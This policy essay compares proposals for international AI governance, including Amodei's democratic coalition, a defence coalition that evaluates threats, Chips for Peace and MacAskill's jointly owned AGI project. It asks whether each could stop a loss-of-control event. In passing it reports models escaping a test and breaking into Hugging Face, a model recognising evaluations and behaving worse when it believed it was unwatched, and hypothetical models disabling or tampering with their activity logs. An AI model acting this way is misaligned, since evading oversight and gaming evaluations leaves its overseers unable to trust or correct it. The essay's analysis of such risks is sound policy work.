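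A rough calculation shows how much the length of the lead depends on other assumptions. Suppose the computing power behind the leading models grows fourfold each year and alone determines how capable they are. A rival with one eleventh as much computing power would need about 21 months to reach the leader's present level, which is within Anthropic's range. But this calculation compares national totals. If four American laboratories divided their country's chips equally and China gave all of its chips to one laboratory, the Chinese laboratory would have more than a third as much computing power as each American one and would be about nine months behind. Distillation or stolen algorithms could shorten the gap further.

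Anthropic also gives figures for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. According to an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, again without a named author, Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This strongly suggests that China cannot soon replace Nvidia with Huawei. Huawei's output could still grow, since the percentage would also halve if Huawei's output rose by 50% while Nvidia's tripled. Product plans can also change. The percentages cover new production by one Chinese company and leave out chips that China already owns, smuggles in, buys under licence or rents abroad. They also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and counting them would widen the American advantage.

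Anthropic then argued that Chinese laboratories take less care over safety:

- As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. None had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, tried a common method of getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.
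- In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models.

The count of 13 laboratories reflects only what they published, and some may have run tests in private. The DeepSeek result shows a large and direct difference, but only for one model from 2025 under one method of attack. That difference matters more because Chinese laboratories often release their model weights, so anyone can remove any safeguards. The DeepSeek and Kimi results both concern misuse. A model's refusal to help build a weapon is weak evidence that it will stay inside a test environment, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were American.

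Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, while chip sellers bear most of the lost revenue. It would also benefit from laws against distillation and from government help in exporting American AI. The figures may still be right, and American officials have made similar accusations about distillation. But governments should have the estimates of the lead and of computing power checked independently before building an alliance on them.

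### The coalition's six goals

The fullest version of the strategy appeared on 10 June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed six goals for a global coalition of democracies:

1. **Supply chain.** Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries.
2. **AI risks.** Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to make biological weapons.
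3. **Benefits.** Trade and regulatory policy would spread AI's economic gains, for example through common approval rules for drugs developed with AI.
4. **Mutual defence.** Members would defend each other with AI, and make sure that together they produced enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power.
5. **Repression.** Members would have to reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards against it at home.
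6. **Economic support.** Members would coordinate their response if AI destroyed jobs, because an employment crisis can spread across borders.

Amodei wanted the coalition to start with countries that already share its values. It would then admit less naturally aligned countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

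By June, the strategy addressed loss of control under its second goal. National governments would do the main work, and the coalition would help them use compatible standards and learn from each other. Amodei modeled the national rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified outside body would test powerful models for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

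Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the American government. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. They would regularly hire an independent evaluator, who would receive the unredacted report, access to the company's most capable models, and answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

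A government agency would enforce the rules. It could seek fines, stop a company from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested several ways to prevent abuse of these powers, such as requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy or to rely on the findings of evaluators and developers instead of its own assessment of the risk.

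### The test for institutional ownership

At the national level, the plan partly passes the four-part test. The agency's mandate explicitly includes loss of control. The government or a common industry fund might pay evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. But Anthropic does not propose giving them their own computing power, so they might have to run their tests on the developer's machines.

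Evaluators would have good access to finished models but less to models in development, and the framework does not place an examiner in the laboratory while a model is training. Suppose a company publishes its risk report in January, finishes a much stronger model in February and starts using it for internal research in March. The next report is due in July. The evaluator is entitled to see the company's most capable systems, so it might learn of the model earlier, but only if a review happened to take place before then.

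Incident reports would fill only part of this gap. Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get round the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and if the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Because the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, any duty OpenAI had to report it could have depended on a legal argument about whether the models had deceived the company and what the test was for.

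The agency could stop a deployment, but Anthropic does not propose a power to stop a training run. The framework uses "deployment" for a company's internal use of a model as well as for public release, so the agency might claim the power to halt internal use, and a developer might challenge that claim in court. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have clear power over both training and internal use.

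The plan fails all four parts of the test at the coalition level because it creates no coalition body to meet them. Members would coordinate standards, but no one would inspect a laboratory on behalf of the others. If American regulators failed to stop a dangerous model, Japan or Germany could ban its sale at home but could not stop the company from using it in California, where it could escape onto the internet and reach their networks.

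The free movement of chips could make this harder to manage. A laboratory that disliked one member's strict regulator might train its next model in another member state. Amodei says that members must meet common standards, so the coalition could threaten to use its main tool, withholding chips, against a member with weak testing rules. He does not propose this, and it would work badly against the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories and designs the chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to withhold equipment, memory or manufacturing, but carrying out the threat would damage the lead that the coalition exists to protect.

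Anthropic acknowledges that work on loss of control is less advanced than work on other risks. The framework lists many measures to help society withstand biological and cyber attacks. For loss of control, it offers two promising directions: ways to detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain or shut down such systems. It assigns neither task to an institution.

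### Dangers before release

Alex Amadori, who works at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, objected that Amodei's rules come too late. He argued that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, while the June essay concentrates on deployment. In *The Three Filters* (2026), he explains why he does not trust developers to be careful before release. Whoever built superintelligence first would gain an insurmountable advantage if it did not kill them, he argues, so everyone in the race has a strong incentive to cut corners. A coalition of democracies would still be in that race and would have the same incentive.

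Experience supports him on timing. OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Nearly all the severe incidents with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A regulator that certifies finished products therefore misses more with AI models than with aircraft, which can't take off by themselves while engineers are still building them.

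Amodei's own evidence also casts doubt on testing before release. In January he reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had recognised during some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations that it was being tested. In another experiment, researchers changed a test model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. He concluded that a badly aligned model might deliberately behave well until its release. Such a model could also fool an outside evaluator, even one with complete independence and plenty of time.

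Anthropic has a partial answer. Its framework would require risk reports to consider internal use, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the company's decisions about both development and deployment. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it also means the company can relax its own rules when they would be most burdensome.

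More broadly, Amodei argues that rules written too early would target the wrong dangers. He accepts that governments may need stronger measures, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for dangers that appear gradually, but it is riskier for loss of control, because the evidence that justifies stronger rules could be an irreversible accident.

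Amadori's alternative has weaknesses too. He wants every government to be confident, at all times, that no one is developing superintelligence. A reader of his essay replied that competitive pressure would undermine a ban as easily as any other plan. A single secret project could defeat it, and the winner would then be a group willing to break international law. Another commenter conceded that a ban could not hold forever but thought it might last for decades. That is far longer than the lead Anthropic hopes to secure, but it depends on inspections that rivals have not yet agreed to.

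### Who belongs, and who decides

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but criticised the closed coalition. Ryan argued that an AI system that escaped control would not distinguish between members and non-members, and that a coalition would struggle to verify what was happening in countries it had excluded. It would also lack legitimacy with countries that had no part in writing the rules, including developing countries with weak health systems and cyberdefences. Ryan pointed out that the nuclear age produced institutions that included rivals, as well as alliances.

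He proposed a United Nations process on verification and a larger role for vulnerable countries in setting standards. He also wanted a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Its powers would go well beyond those of the nuclear inspectors.

Ryan acknowledged that verification is difficult. In 2001, for example, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He took this difficulty as a reason to start early. Amodei could reply that the most capable laboratories are already inside his coalition, so good rules there would cover the most dangerous systems first. But this reply weakens as Chinese laboratories catch up, and it assumes that coalition members will regulate their own companies strictly.

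Ryan did not question which countries count as democracies, and Amodei does not say who would decide. The magazine Current Affairs attacked Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It said the American government, which would have access to the coalition's most powerful AI, had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another into submission.

Amodei trusts democracies less than this criticism suggests. He ranked them second among the actors who might abuse AI, and he wants laws against mass surveillance and against using fully autonomous weapons at home. His fifth goal would make such safeguards a condition of membership in the coalition. Less naturally aligned countries could also join if they met the standards, so membership would depend more on how a government behaves than on whether it is called a democracy.

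Someone would still have to judge that conduct. The other members could cut off chips to a small member that used AI to track dissidents, but to punish the United States for the same thing, they would have to break with the country that supplies most of their AI. Even a fair admission process would do little to solve the safety problem, since a country with free elections can still have careless laboratories.

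### A lead in what?

Amodei has compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the case for such danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He was responding to a later essay from September, in which Amodei called for a slowdown limited by the American lead, but the criticism applies to the earlier essays too.

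Bauschard asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another had more AI working in its factories and vehicles. A small advantage could disappear with the next release. Even a superior model cannot produce drones without minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers. A serious danger would require a more specific advantage, such as a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways American defences could not detect or repair.

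RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly rejects the picture of a sprint in which the first country to reach AGI wins. It predicts a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. On this view, a 12-month lead in the best model might matter less than how quickly a country's businesses and government learn to use AI.

Anthropic had anticipated part of this in its May paper, where it treats domestic adoption and worldwide distribution as separate areas of competition and warns that China could win in them with slightly weaker models. It also gives reasons for concern about the Chinese government, including automated surveillance in Xinjiang and the military's purchase of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These examples make a strong case for keeping powerful tools from the Chinese state. Anthropic's further claim that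 a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate other countries depends, like Aschenbrenner's argument, on how quickly a government could turn AI into working weapons.

Bauschard agrees that the United States could not safely stop developing AI while China continued, and that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. But he sees a contradiction in how Amodei writes about China. When Amodei discusses safety, he warns that AI systems may escape human control, yet when he discusses military power, he expects them to obey whichever government owns them.

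Amodei had partly answered this in the September essay by writing that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, although OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face by then.

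## A defence coalition built around evaluating threats

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both begin with a forecast of how powerful AI will become, and how soon. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a coalition whose first job would be to find out how dangerous the technology is. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it with three other prominent Americans: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Jason Matheny, then president of RAND. They argued that the United States and its partners must prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with the most advanced models.

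They take no position on how near AGI is or how dangerous it would be. They want governments to first build what they call a base camp, from which governments can judge the worst dangers and start work on countermeasures. They leave the separate question of whether to push for the AGI "summit" for later. This makes the plan easier to accept. A minister who thinks AGI is decades away could still fund it, because AI already helps hackers and may soon help people who want to make biological weapons.

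The coalition would assess threats, develop countermeasures, and work out how societies need to prepare. Zelikow and his co-authors wanted democracies to have an advantage in AI, but they warned against assuming that the United States was far ahead. They cited Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that had beaten Meta's Llama 3.1 on a broad range of benchmarks. Tencent had also published the model's weights, so anyone could run it. A coalition that evaluates threats would still be useful, and arguably more necessary, if its members lost their lead.

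### Three circles of cooperation

The smallest circle would do the secret defence work. It would grow out of the American and British AI safety institutes, which had signed a cooperation agreement and begun testing models from three leading companies before release. Zelikow and his co-authors advise against automatically extending it to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because that alliance developed around intercepting communications. They do not say which other allies should join, and call that choice one of the hardest facing governments in 2025.

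They also have practical reasons for wanting a coalition. AI companies recruit worldwide, and enough of their staff would have to believe that the work made many countries safer. A purely American programme might struggle to keep those staff. American rules on exporting military technology could hinder joint work, which is one reason to leave civilian institutes in charge.

A larger circle would include a suppliers' group for computing hardware. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply chain outside China. Together they might offer other countries the benefits of safe AI in return for safeguards, along the lines of Atoms for Peace. Zelikow and his co-authors consider this worth studying but do not endorse it. Safety institutes from many countries would also meet to discuss common problems.

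China could join the suppliers' group if it set up a safety institute. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, which published the proposal, Zelikow said that the Chinese share many concerns about AI safety but could not belong to the inner group that studies the most dangerous capabilities. China would still be a strange member of the suppliers' group, because the group's power comes from being able to withhold hardware, and China is the main country from which the United States withholds it. The plan does not specify whether China would have a say over those controls.

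The widest circle is scientific and is modelled on the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, which at the time had thirty member countries, including China. Zelikow and his co-authors want the panel to stay independent of political pressure and to work faster than United Nations bodies usually do.

Sorting cooperation by secrecy works well for hostile use, since a government should hide its defences from a likely attacker. It works less well for loss of control. If the inner group found a reliable sign that a model was deceiving its testers, the United States would want Chinese laboratories to look for it too. The plan allows for this, since the outer circles are supposed to spread guidance from the secret work, but someone in the inner group would have to agree to release it.

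### The case against copying arms control

Zelikow and his co-authors think past arms control is a poor template for AI. Companies control the technology, and governments have not yet worked out how to deal with them, so it is too early to divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots", as the nuclear treaties did. They also find the record of more inclusive agreements, such as those on biological and chemical weapons, discouraging. In their view, arms control succeeded when opponents shared some understanding of what each side needed and what inspectors could check. The first American-Soviet nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, took eighteen years to reach, and by then the worst of the confrontation had passed.

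Eighteen years is a fair measure of how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to restrain the arms race itself, even though both were among twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. HISTORY.com's *Antarctica made a military-free continent* (2009) describes the treaty as the first arms control agreement of the Cold War, and according to *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), it also pioneered a comprehensive system of inspections. But it did not require either country to give up any of its nuclear weapons.

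Much of the delay came from a dispute over inspections. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how Washington insisted on them while Moscow suspected that inspectors would be spies. The two countries and Britain nevertheless stopped full-scale tests for nearly three years from late 1958, without a treaty. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, and the negotiators finished in ten days. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades, so the treaty reduced fallout but didn't stop the development of new weapons.

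An equally simple agreement on AI would be harder to find. The sceptics are right that checking would be difficult, since a satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. But the three-year pause supports their critics, because it shows that rivals can sometimes hold back before agreeing how to check on each other.

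The historian Niall Ferguson, also at the Hoover Institution, draws the opposite conclusion from the Cold War. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues that the Soviets were not ready to limit their strategic weapons until they had caught up. He thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and fears an American attack, and that the United States also needs restraint because it cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race. Whether a weaker rival prefers to negotiate or to catch up first depends on how it judges its own prospects, and the Soviet example alone cannot show which China would prefer.

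Zelikow and his co-authors objected to arms control partly because governments had not yet seriously evaluated how adversaries might threaten them with AI. The coalition they proposed would carry out those evaluations, so its success would weaken their case against negotiating.

### Two threats in the mandate

The plan's most distinctive feature is that it makes the American government "formally responsible for authoritatively evaluating two kinds of threats". One is hostile use of the most advanced models, including models that enemies design themselves. The other is loss of control of a highly capable model that is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't intend. Governments would designate one or more institutions to lead the most sensitive evaluations. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei, in his first version of the entente, had made a separate body responsible for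 loss of control.

However, the detailed work programme is mostly about hostile use. Its first half covers private companies' products and "grave dangers of misuse". Evaluators would test what people could do with a model after removing its safeguards, judge whether the risks were manageable, and publish guidance on good practice. The second half covers hostile tools and weapons, such as a system that a foreign government trains on military or satellite data. Neither half has a section on AI systems that escape human control.

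The programme does touch on the subject. Zelikow and his co-authors suggest that governments prepare a playbook for when AI systems begin to improve themselves, which they thought could happen in 2025. They say officials using it would need continuing access to the most advanced models to decide whether to take "extraordinary measures to secure them". They do not say whether this means guarding the models against thieves, restraining the models themselves, or both. They also say that countermeasures for AI safety will probably involve advanced AI.

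The emphasis on enemies grew as the proposal spread. The four key takeaways on the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* page cover dangerous enemies, the three circles, the partnership with industry and openly released models, but not loss of control. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, with voluntary access for the government. It did not mention loss of control either.

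In the Hoover interview, Zelikow said that some leading scientists consider the danger of rogue AI very serious, others do not, and "we don't know who's right". He argued that government should therefore evaluate the threat. That is a good reason to start a research programme, but it does not explain why the programme should be more limited than the one for hostile use. Zelikow and his co-authors were also uncertain about the danger of hostile use, yet they recommended a massive public effort to investigate it.

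Some of the work would serve both purposes. Governments need to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network, because a spy might order it to or it might do so unprompted. But the two threats require different experiments. Evaluators study hostile use by trying to get the most harmful behaviour they can from a model, as an enemy would. To study loss of control, they have to learn what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, during long tasks and in settings that appear unmonitored. A test of hacking skill could have shown that OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face, but not that they would do it.

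Even a very good evaluator cannot certify that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to find a security flaw in the laboratory may find it when a user gives it better tools or more time. Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, a problem the British institute is studying, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

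### Who would do the research

Companies would do most of the evaluation. Zelikow and his co-authors saw no prospect that public institutions could match the companies' capital, staff and knowledge. They wanted governments to invest in national laboratories and universities, and to work with independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Public evaluators would need enough expertise to judge the companies' work, since companies "should not grade their own homework", but they would not repeat every expensive test. A year later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, still found technical expertise concentrated in a handful of companies, and expected voluntary information-sharing with the government to be insufficient.

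Hostile tools fall outside the companies' natural interests because no customer would pay for research on them. The companies also lack the classified information to study them properly. The government would therefore have to commission this research and pay for the training runs.

The plan does not similarly commission research into making AI systems controllable. Companies have some reason to do this research anyway, because customers do not want a product that ignores instructions. But a model can be reliable enough to sell and still be dangerous in rare situations, and the company would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. Evaluators can tell a government that a model is misaligned, but someone still has to discover how to fix it. The British institute, AISI, has taken on some of this work. Its paper *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes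 research on loss of control as well as misuse, done by the institute and by groups it funds.

### Dangerous models for defensive research

The coalition would also build AI models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Zelikow and his co-authors compare this with vaccine research, in which scientists work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, inside laboratories with elaborate safeguards. Studying a harmful model could help defenders prepare countermeasures and help intelligence agencies recognise signs that another country was building one.

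The obvious drawback is that a dangerous system would exist that might otherwise not. A spy who stole it would get a finished weapon, and a rival who heard about it might not believe that it was for defence. Smallpox gives some reason for caution about containment, since the last person known to have died of it, in 1978, worked in a British building that housed a smallpox laboratory. A capable model trained to attack networks might search for a way out of its laboratory, which a virus does not do.

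Zelikow and his co-authors call the work "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging". They want the government to regulate its safety and security the way it regulates research on the most extreme biological hazards. Citing RAND researchers, they say the strictest security precautions would probably be necessary and would require significant government help. But the government would then be supervising a programme it had ordered itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did. The plan does not name an independent body to watch the evaluators, although their laboratory could become a source of the danger they are supposed to assess.

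### Evaluators who are not regulators

The coalition's evaluators would have no regulatory powers. Zelikow and his co-authors argue that regulation is a national responsibility, and that a body working for several countries cannot regulate for all of them. The body would also handle companies' most valuable secrets, so it should stay separate from the national authorities. Deciding whether a product's benefits justify its dangers is a political judgement, which they would leave to democratic governments, with the evaluators providing the information those governments need.

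This separation has worked elsewhere. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't need the power to ground aircraft, because the Federal Aviation Administration has it. The coalition plan creates an investigator but no agency with the equivalent power to intervene. Zelikow said in the interview that his group had not called for mandates to ban research, which he thought would probably be futile.

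Suppose the evaluators discover in March that an unreleased American model has been switching off the software that records its actions. They inform the company, the American government and their British colleagues. The company thinks they have misread the logs, and it wants to finish training by May. Under the plan, there are several ways to put pressure on it:

- **Liability.** If the evaluators' findings showed catastrophic risks that outweighed a product's usefulness, its maker could face damages large enough to bankrupt it.
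- **The playbook.** The government could take its unspecified "extraordinary measures" if it had prepared them and had the legal authority.
- **The Defense Production Act.** This law lets the president demand information from companies, require them to take part in defence work, and claim chips and other supplies for it.

The threat of a lawsuit might work well on a company preparing a public launch. It is weaker while the company is only training the model or using it internally, because nobody outside has yet bought it or been harmed by it. It is weakest against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The Defense Production Act is more forceful, since a president could use it to claim a laboratory's chips for defence work and so interrupt a training run. But the power belongs to the president, its purpose is to supply national defence, and Zelikow and his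 co-authors advise against relying too heavily on "blunt coercion".

They come closest to a stopping rule with open-weight models, which a company cannot recall once people have downloaded them. They propose a presumption against releasing the most advanced ones without an independent evaluation, though they say enforcing restrictions may require new laws. They also accept that governments may later decide to oversee training or limit who can build more advanced AI, so a better-informed government might create the power to stop a training run.

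The coalition does better on the other parts of the test. Its mandate explicitly includes loss of control. It could get computing power through the Defense Production Act and from the secure facilities that the Energy Department was planning at Oak Ridge and Livermore, which are more definite sources than most of the other designs offer. But the plan sets no budget and reserves nothing for loss of control, so the study of hostile tools could use most of the computing power.

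Evaluators would have good access if companies cooperated as Zelikow and his co-authors hoped. They want evaluators to work both inside and outside the companies, and the president could demand information from any company that refused. Britain's experience shows that voluntary access can fall short. In May 2026 The Star reported that the British institute had no regulatory power and that its researchers did not receive information about how developers train the top models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a regulator could act on the evaluators' findings, so the evaluators would not need regulatory powers themselves, but conditions on public release would still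 come too late to stop a model from escaping during training.

The coalition could give allies early warning of dangerous models, which Aschenbrenner's plan does not clearly offer. British evaluators working alongside Americans could learn that a model in California was dangerous and warn their ministers. The ministers could then press Washington to act, but they would have no means of making it do so.

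### Chips for Peace

A proposal from five months earlier fills part of this gap by making regulation a condition of membership. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, suggested that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of a group. Its members would commit to regulating the development and deployment of advanced AI at home, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and working together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. He named both misuse and loss of control among the catastrophes that the rules should prevent.

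Members would negotiate common safety standards, and each government would write them into law. Regulators would look for developers the standards might cover by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing power. Regulators would also test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and restrict those that posed a serious threat. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members for compliance, and members would also review one another. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and AI models.

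Amodei's later coalition would also require common standards, but O'Keefe spells out how members would check compliance and what would happen to those that failed. Unlike the defence coalition, his plan therefore provides a regulator who could act on an evaluator's warning. International inspectors, however, could report that a government was too lenient but could not halt a particular training run, and a model might escape long before the other members agreed to expel its host country. O'Keefe thought states were unlikely to let an international body regulate their AI industries directly.

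O'Keefe acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. It would need a sizable budget, with no assurance that governments would provide it. It works best if private companies build the most advanced AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments might be lenient towards companies they considered important to national security, and might be even harder to restrain if they built the systems themselves, as Aschenbrenner wanted. O'Keefe also left open whether only democracies should belong. He wrote that if China developed its own supply of advanced chips, the arrangement would be seriously weakened unless China joined.

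As in Amodei's coalition, the threat of losing access to chips would matter least to the United States. O'Keefe wanted procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone on export controls. But he also expected the most influential members, "such as the U.S.", to use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to correct other countries' lapses, and he did not say who would correct lapses by those members.

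## A jointly owned AGI project in which allies hold votes

Allies would have a better chance of restraining the United States if they owned part of the project. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, develops this idea in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would set up an organisation with a near-monopoly on building AGI. The United States would make the everyday decisions, and its partners would have a say in a few major ones. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress, and according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought does not plan to continue most of this research.

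### How Intelsat worked

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite communications system. The United States already led in communications satellites and could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that no ally put much pressure on it to share.

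The United States shared the network because it wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and a network imposed by Washington would have undermined that aim. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private network for rich countries. The United States also needed other governments to build or allow ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies.

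In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their capital and access to the technology. COMSAT, a private company created under an act of Congress, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%, and it was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

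Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

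Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT gradually lost management of the system.

MacAskill borrows the weighted votes, the small founding group and the temporary first agreement. AGI would matter much more to armed forces than civilian satellites did, which makes sharing it harder. But the allies' hold on chip supplies would give them a stronger bargaining position than the Europeans had in 1964.

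The promise to renegotiate may work less well for AGI. In the 1960s people expected the American lead to shrink, but AGI might widen it, and Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. MacAskill's treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the United States might no longer need its partners by the time they negotiated those terms.

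### Votes, data centres and keys

The project would have nine founders. Five are the Five Eyes countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chances that China will join later. Taiwan could still apply to join as an ordinary member.

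The United States would get 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The treaty would reserve another 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would not get votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which laboratory to hire, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what limits to put on the written principles that govern its behaviour. One such limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

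The project would hire one or more existing laboratories and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it if the developers get far enough ahead to stop and start when they need to. But a much larger run could produce a model that its testers understand less well, just when they have to decide whether to stop.

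Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To protect an encryption key *s*, a computer chooses five random numbers and builds the formula *p(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵*, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. It gives each of the nine founders the value of *p* at a different point. Any six founders can combine their values to work out the formula and recover *s*, but five can learn nothing about it.

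MacAskill wants these safeguards mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. They protect less against loss of control. The laboratory normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so divided keys protect stored copies but do not restrain a model that is already running. The switches could stop a running model unless it had disabled them or copied itself elsewhere.

MacAskill does not say when a leader could use the switches. If any one of the nine could shut down every data centre, New Zealand could halt the whole project. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he admits that the United States might not accept this. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the chips were divided in proportion to equity, the average ally would own about 2–3% of them, and destroying these would barely slow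 the project.

### A vote on a safety delay

MacAskill does not divide the allies' 15% of the votes among them. Suppose that Britain, Germany and Japan get 3% each, South Korea 2%, Canada 1.5%, Australia and the Netherlands 1% each, and New Zealand 0.5%. Other countries hold the remaining 33%.

Suppose that in March, tests suggest a half-trained model has been tampering with the records of its own activity. All eight allies want to pause training for three months, and every other country supports them. Together they hold 48% of the votes, so the United States can block the pause. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include a pause in training, so a simple majority decides, and the United States has one by itself. It could also order a pause that everyone else opposed, and end that pause at any time.

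By June the model is finished and the United States wants to deploy it, which is a major decision. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands agree, bringing the total to 61% of the votes. Smaller members add 6%, and the proposal passes the two-thirds mark. But only five founders support it, and it needs six. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with 6% of the votes between them, can block deployment until one of them agrees.

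| | Pause in training | Delay before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can force it?** | The United States alone | The United States alone, any four founders, or countries with more than a third of the votes |
| **Who can block it?** | The United States alone | Countries with two thirds of the votes, including at least six founders |
| **Who can end it?** | The United States alone | Countries with two thirds of the votes, including at least six founders |

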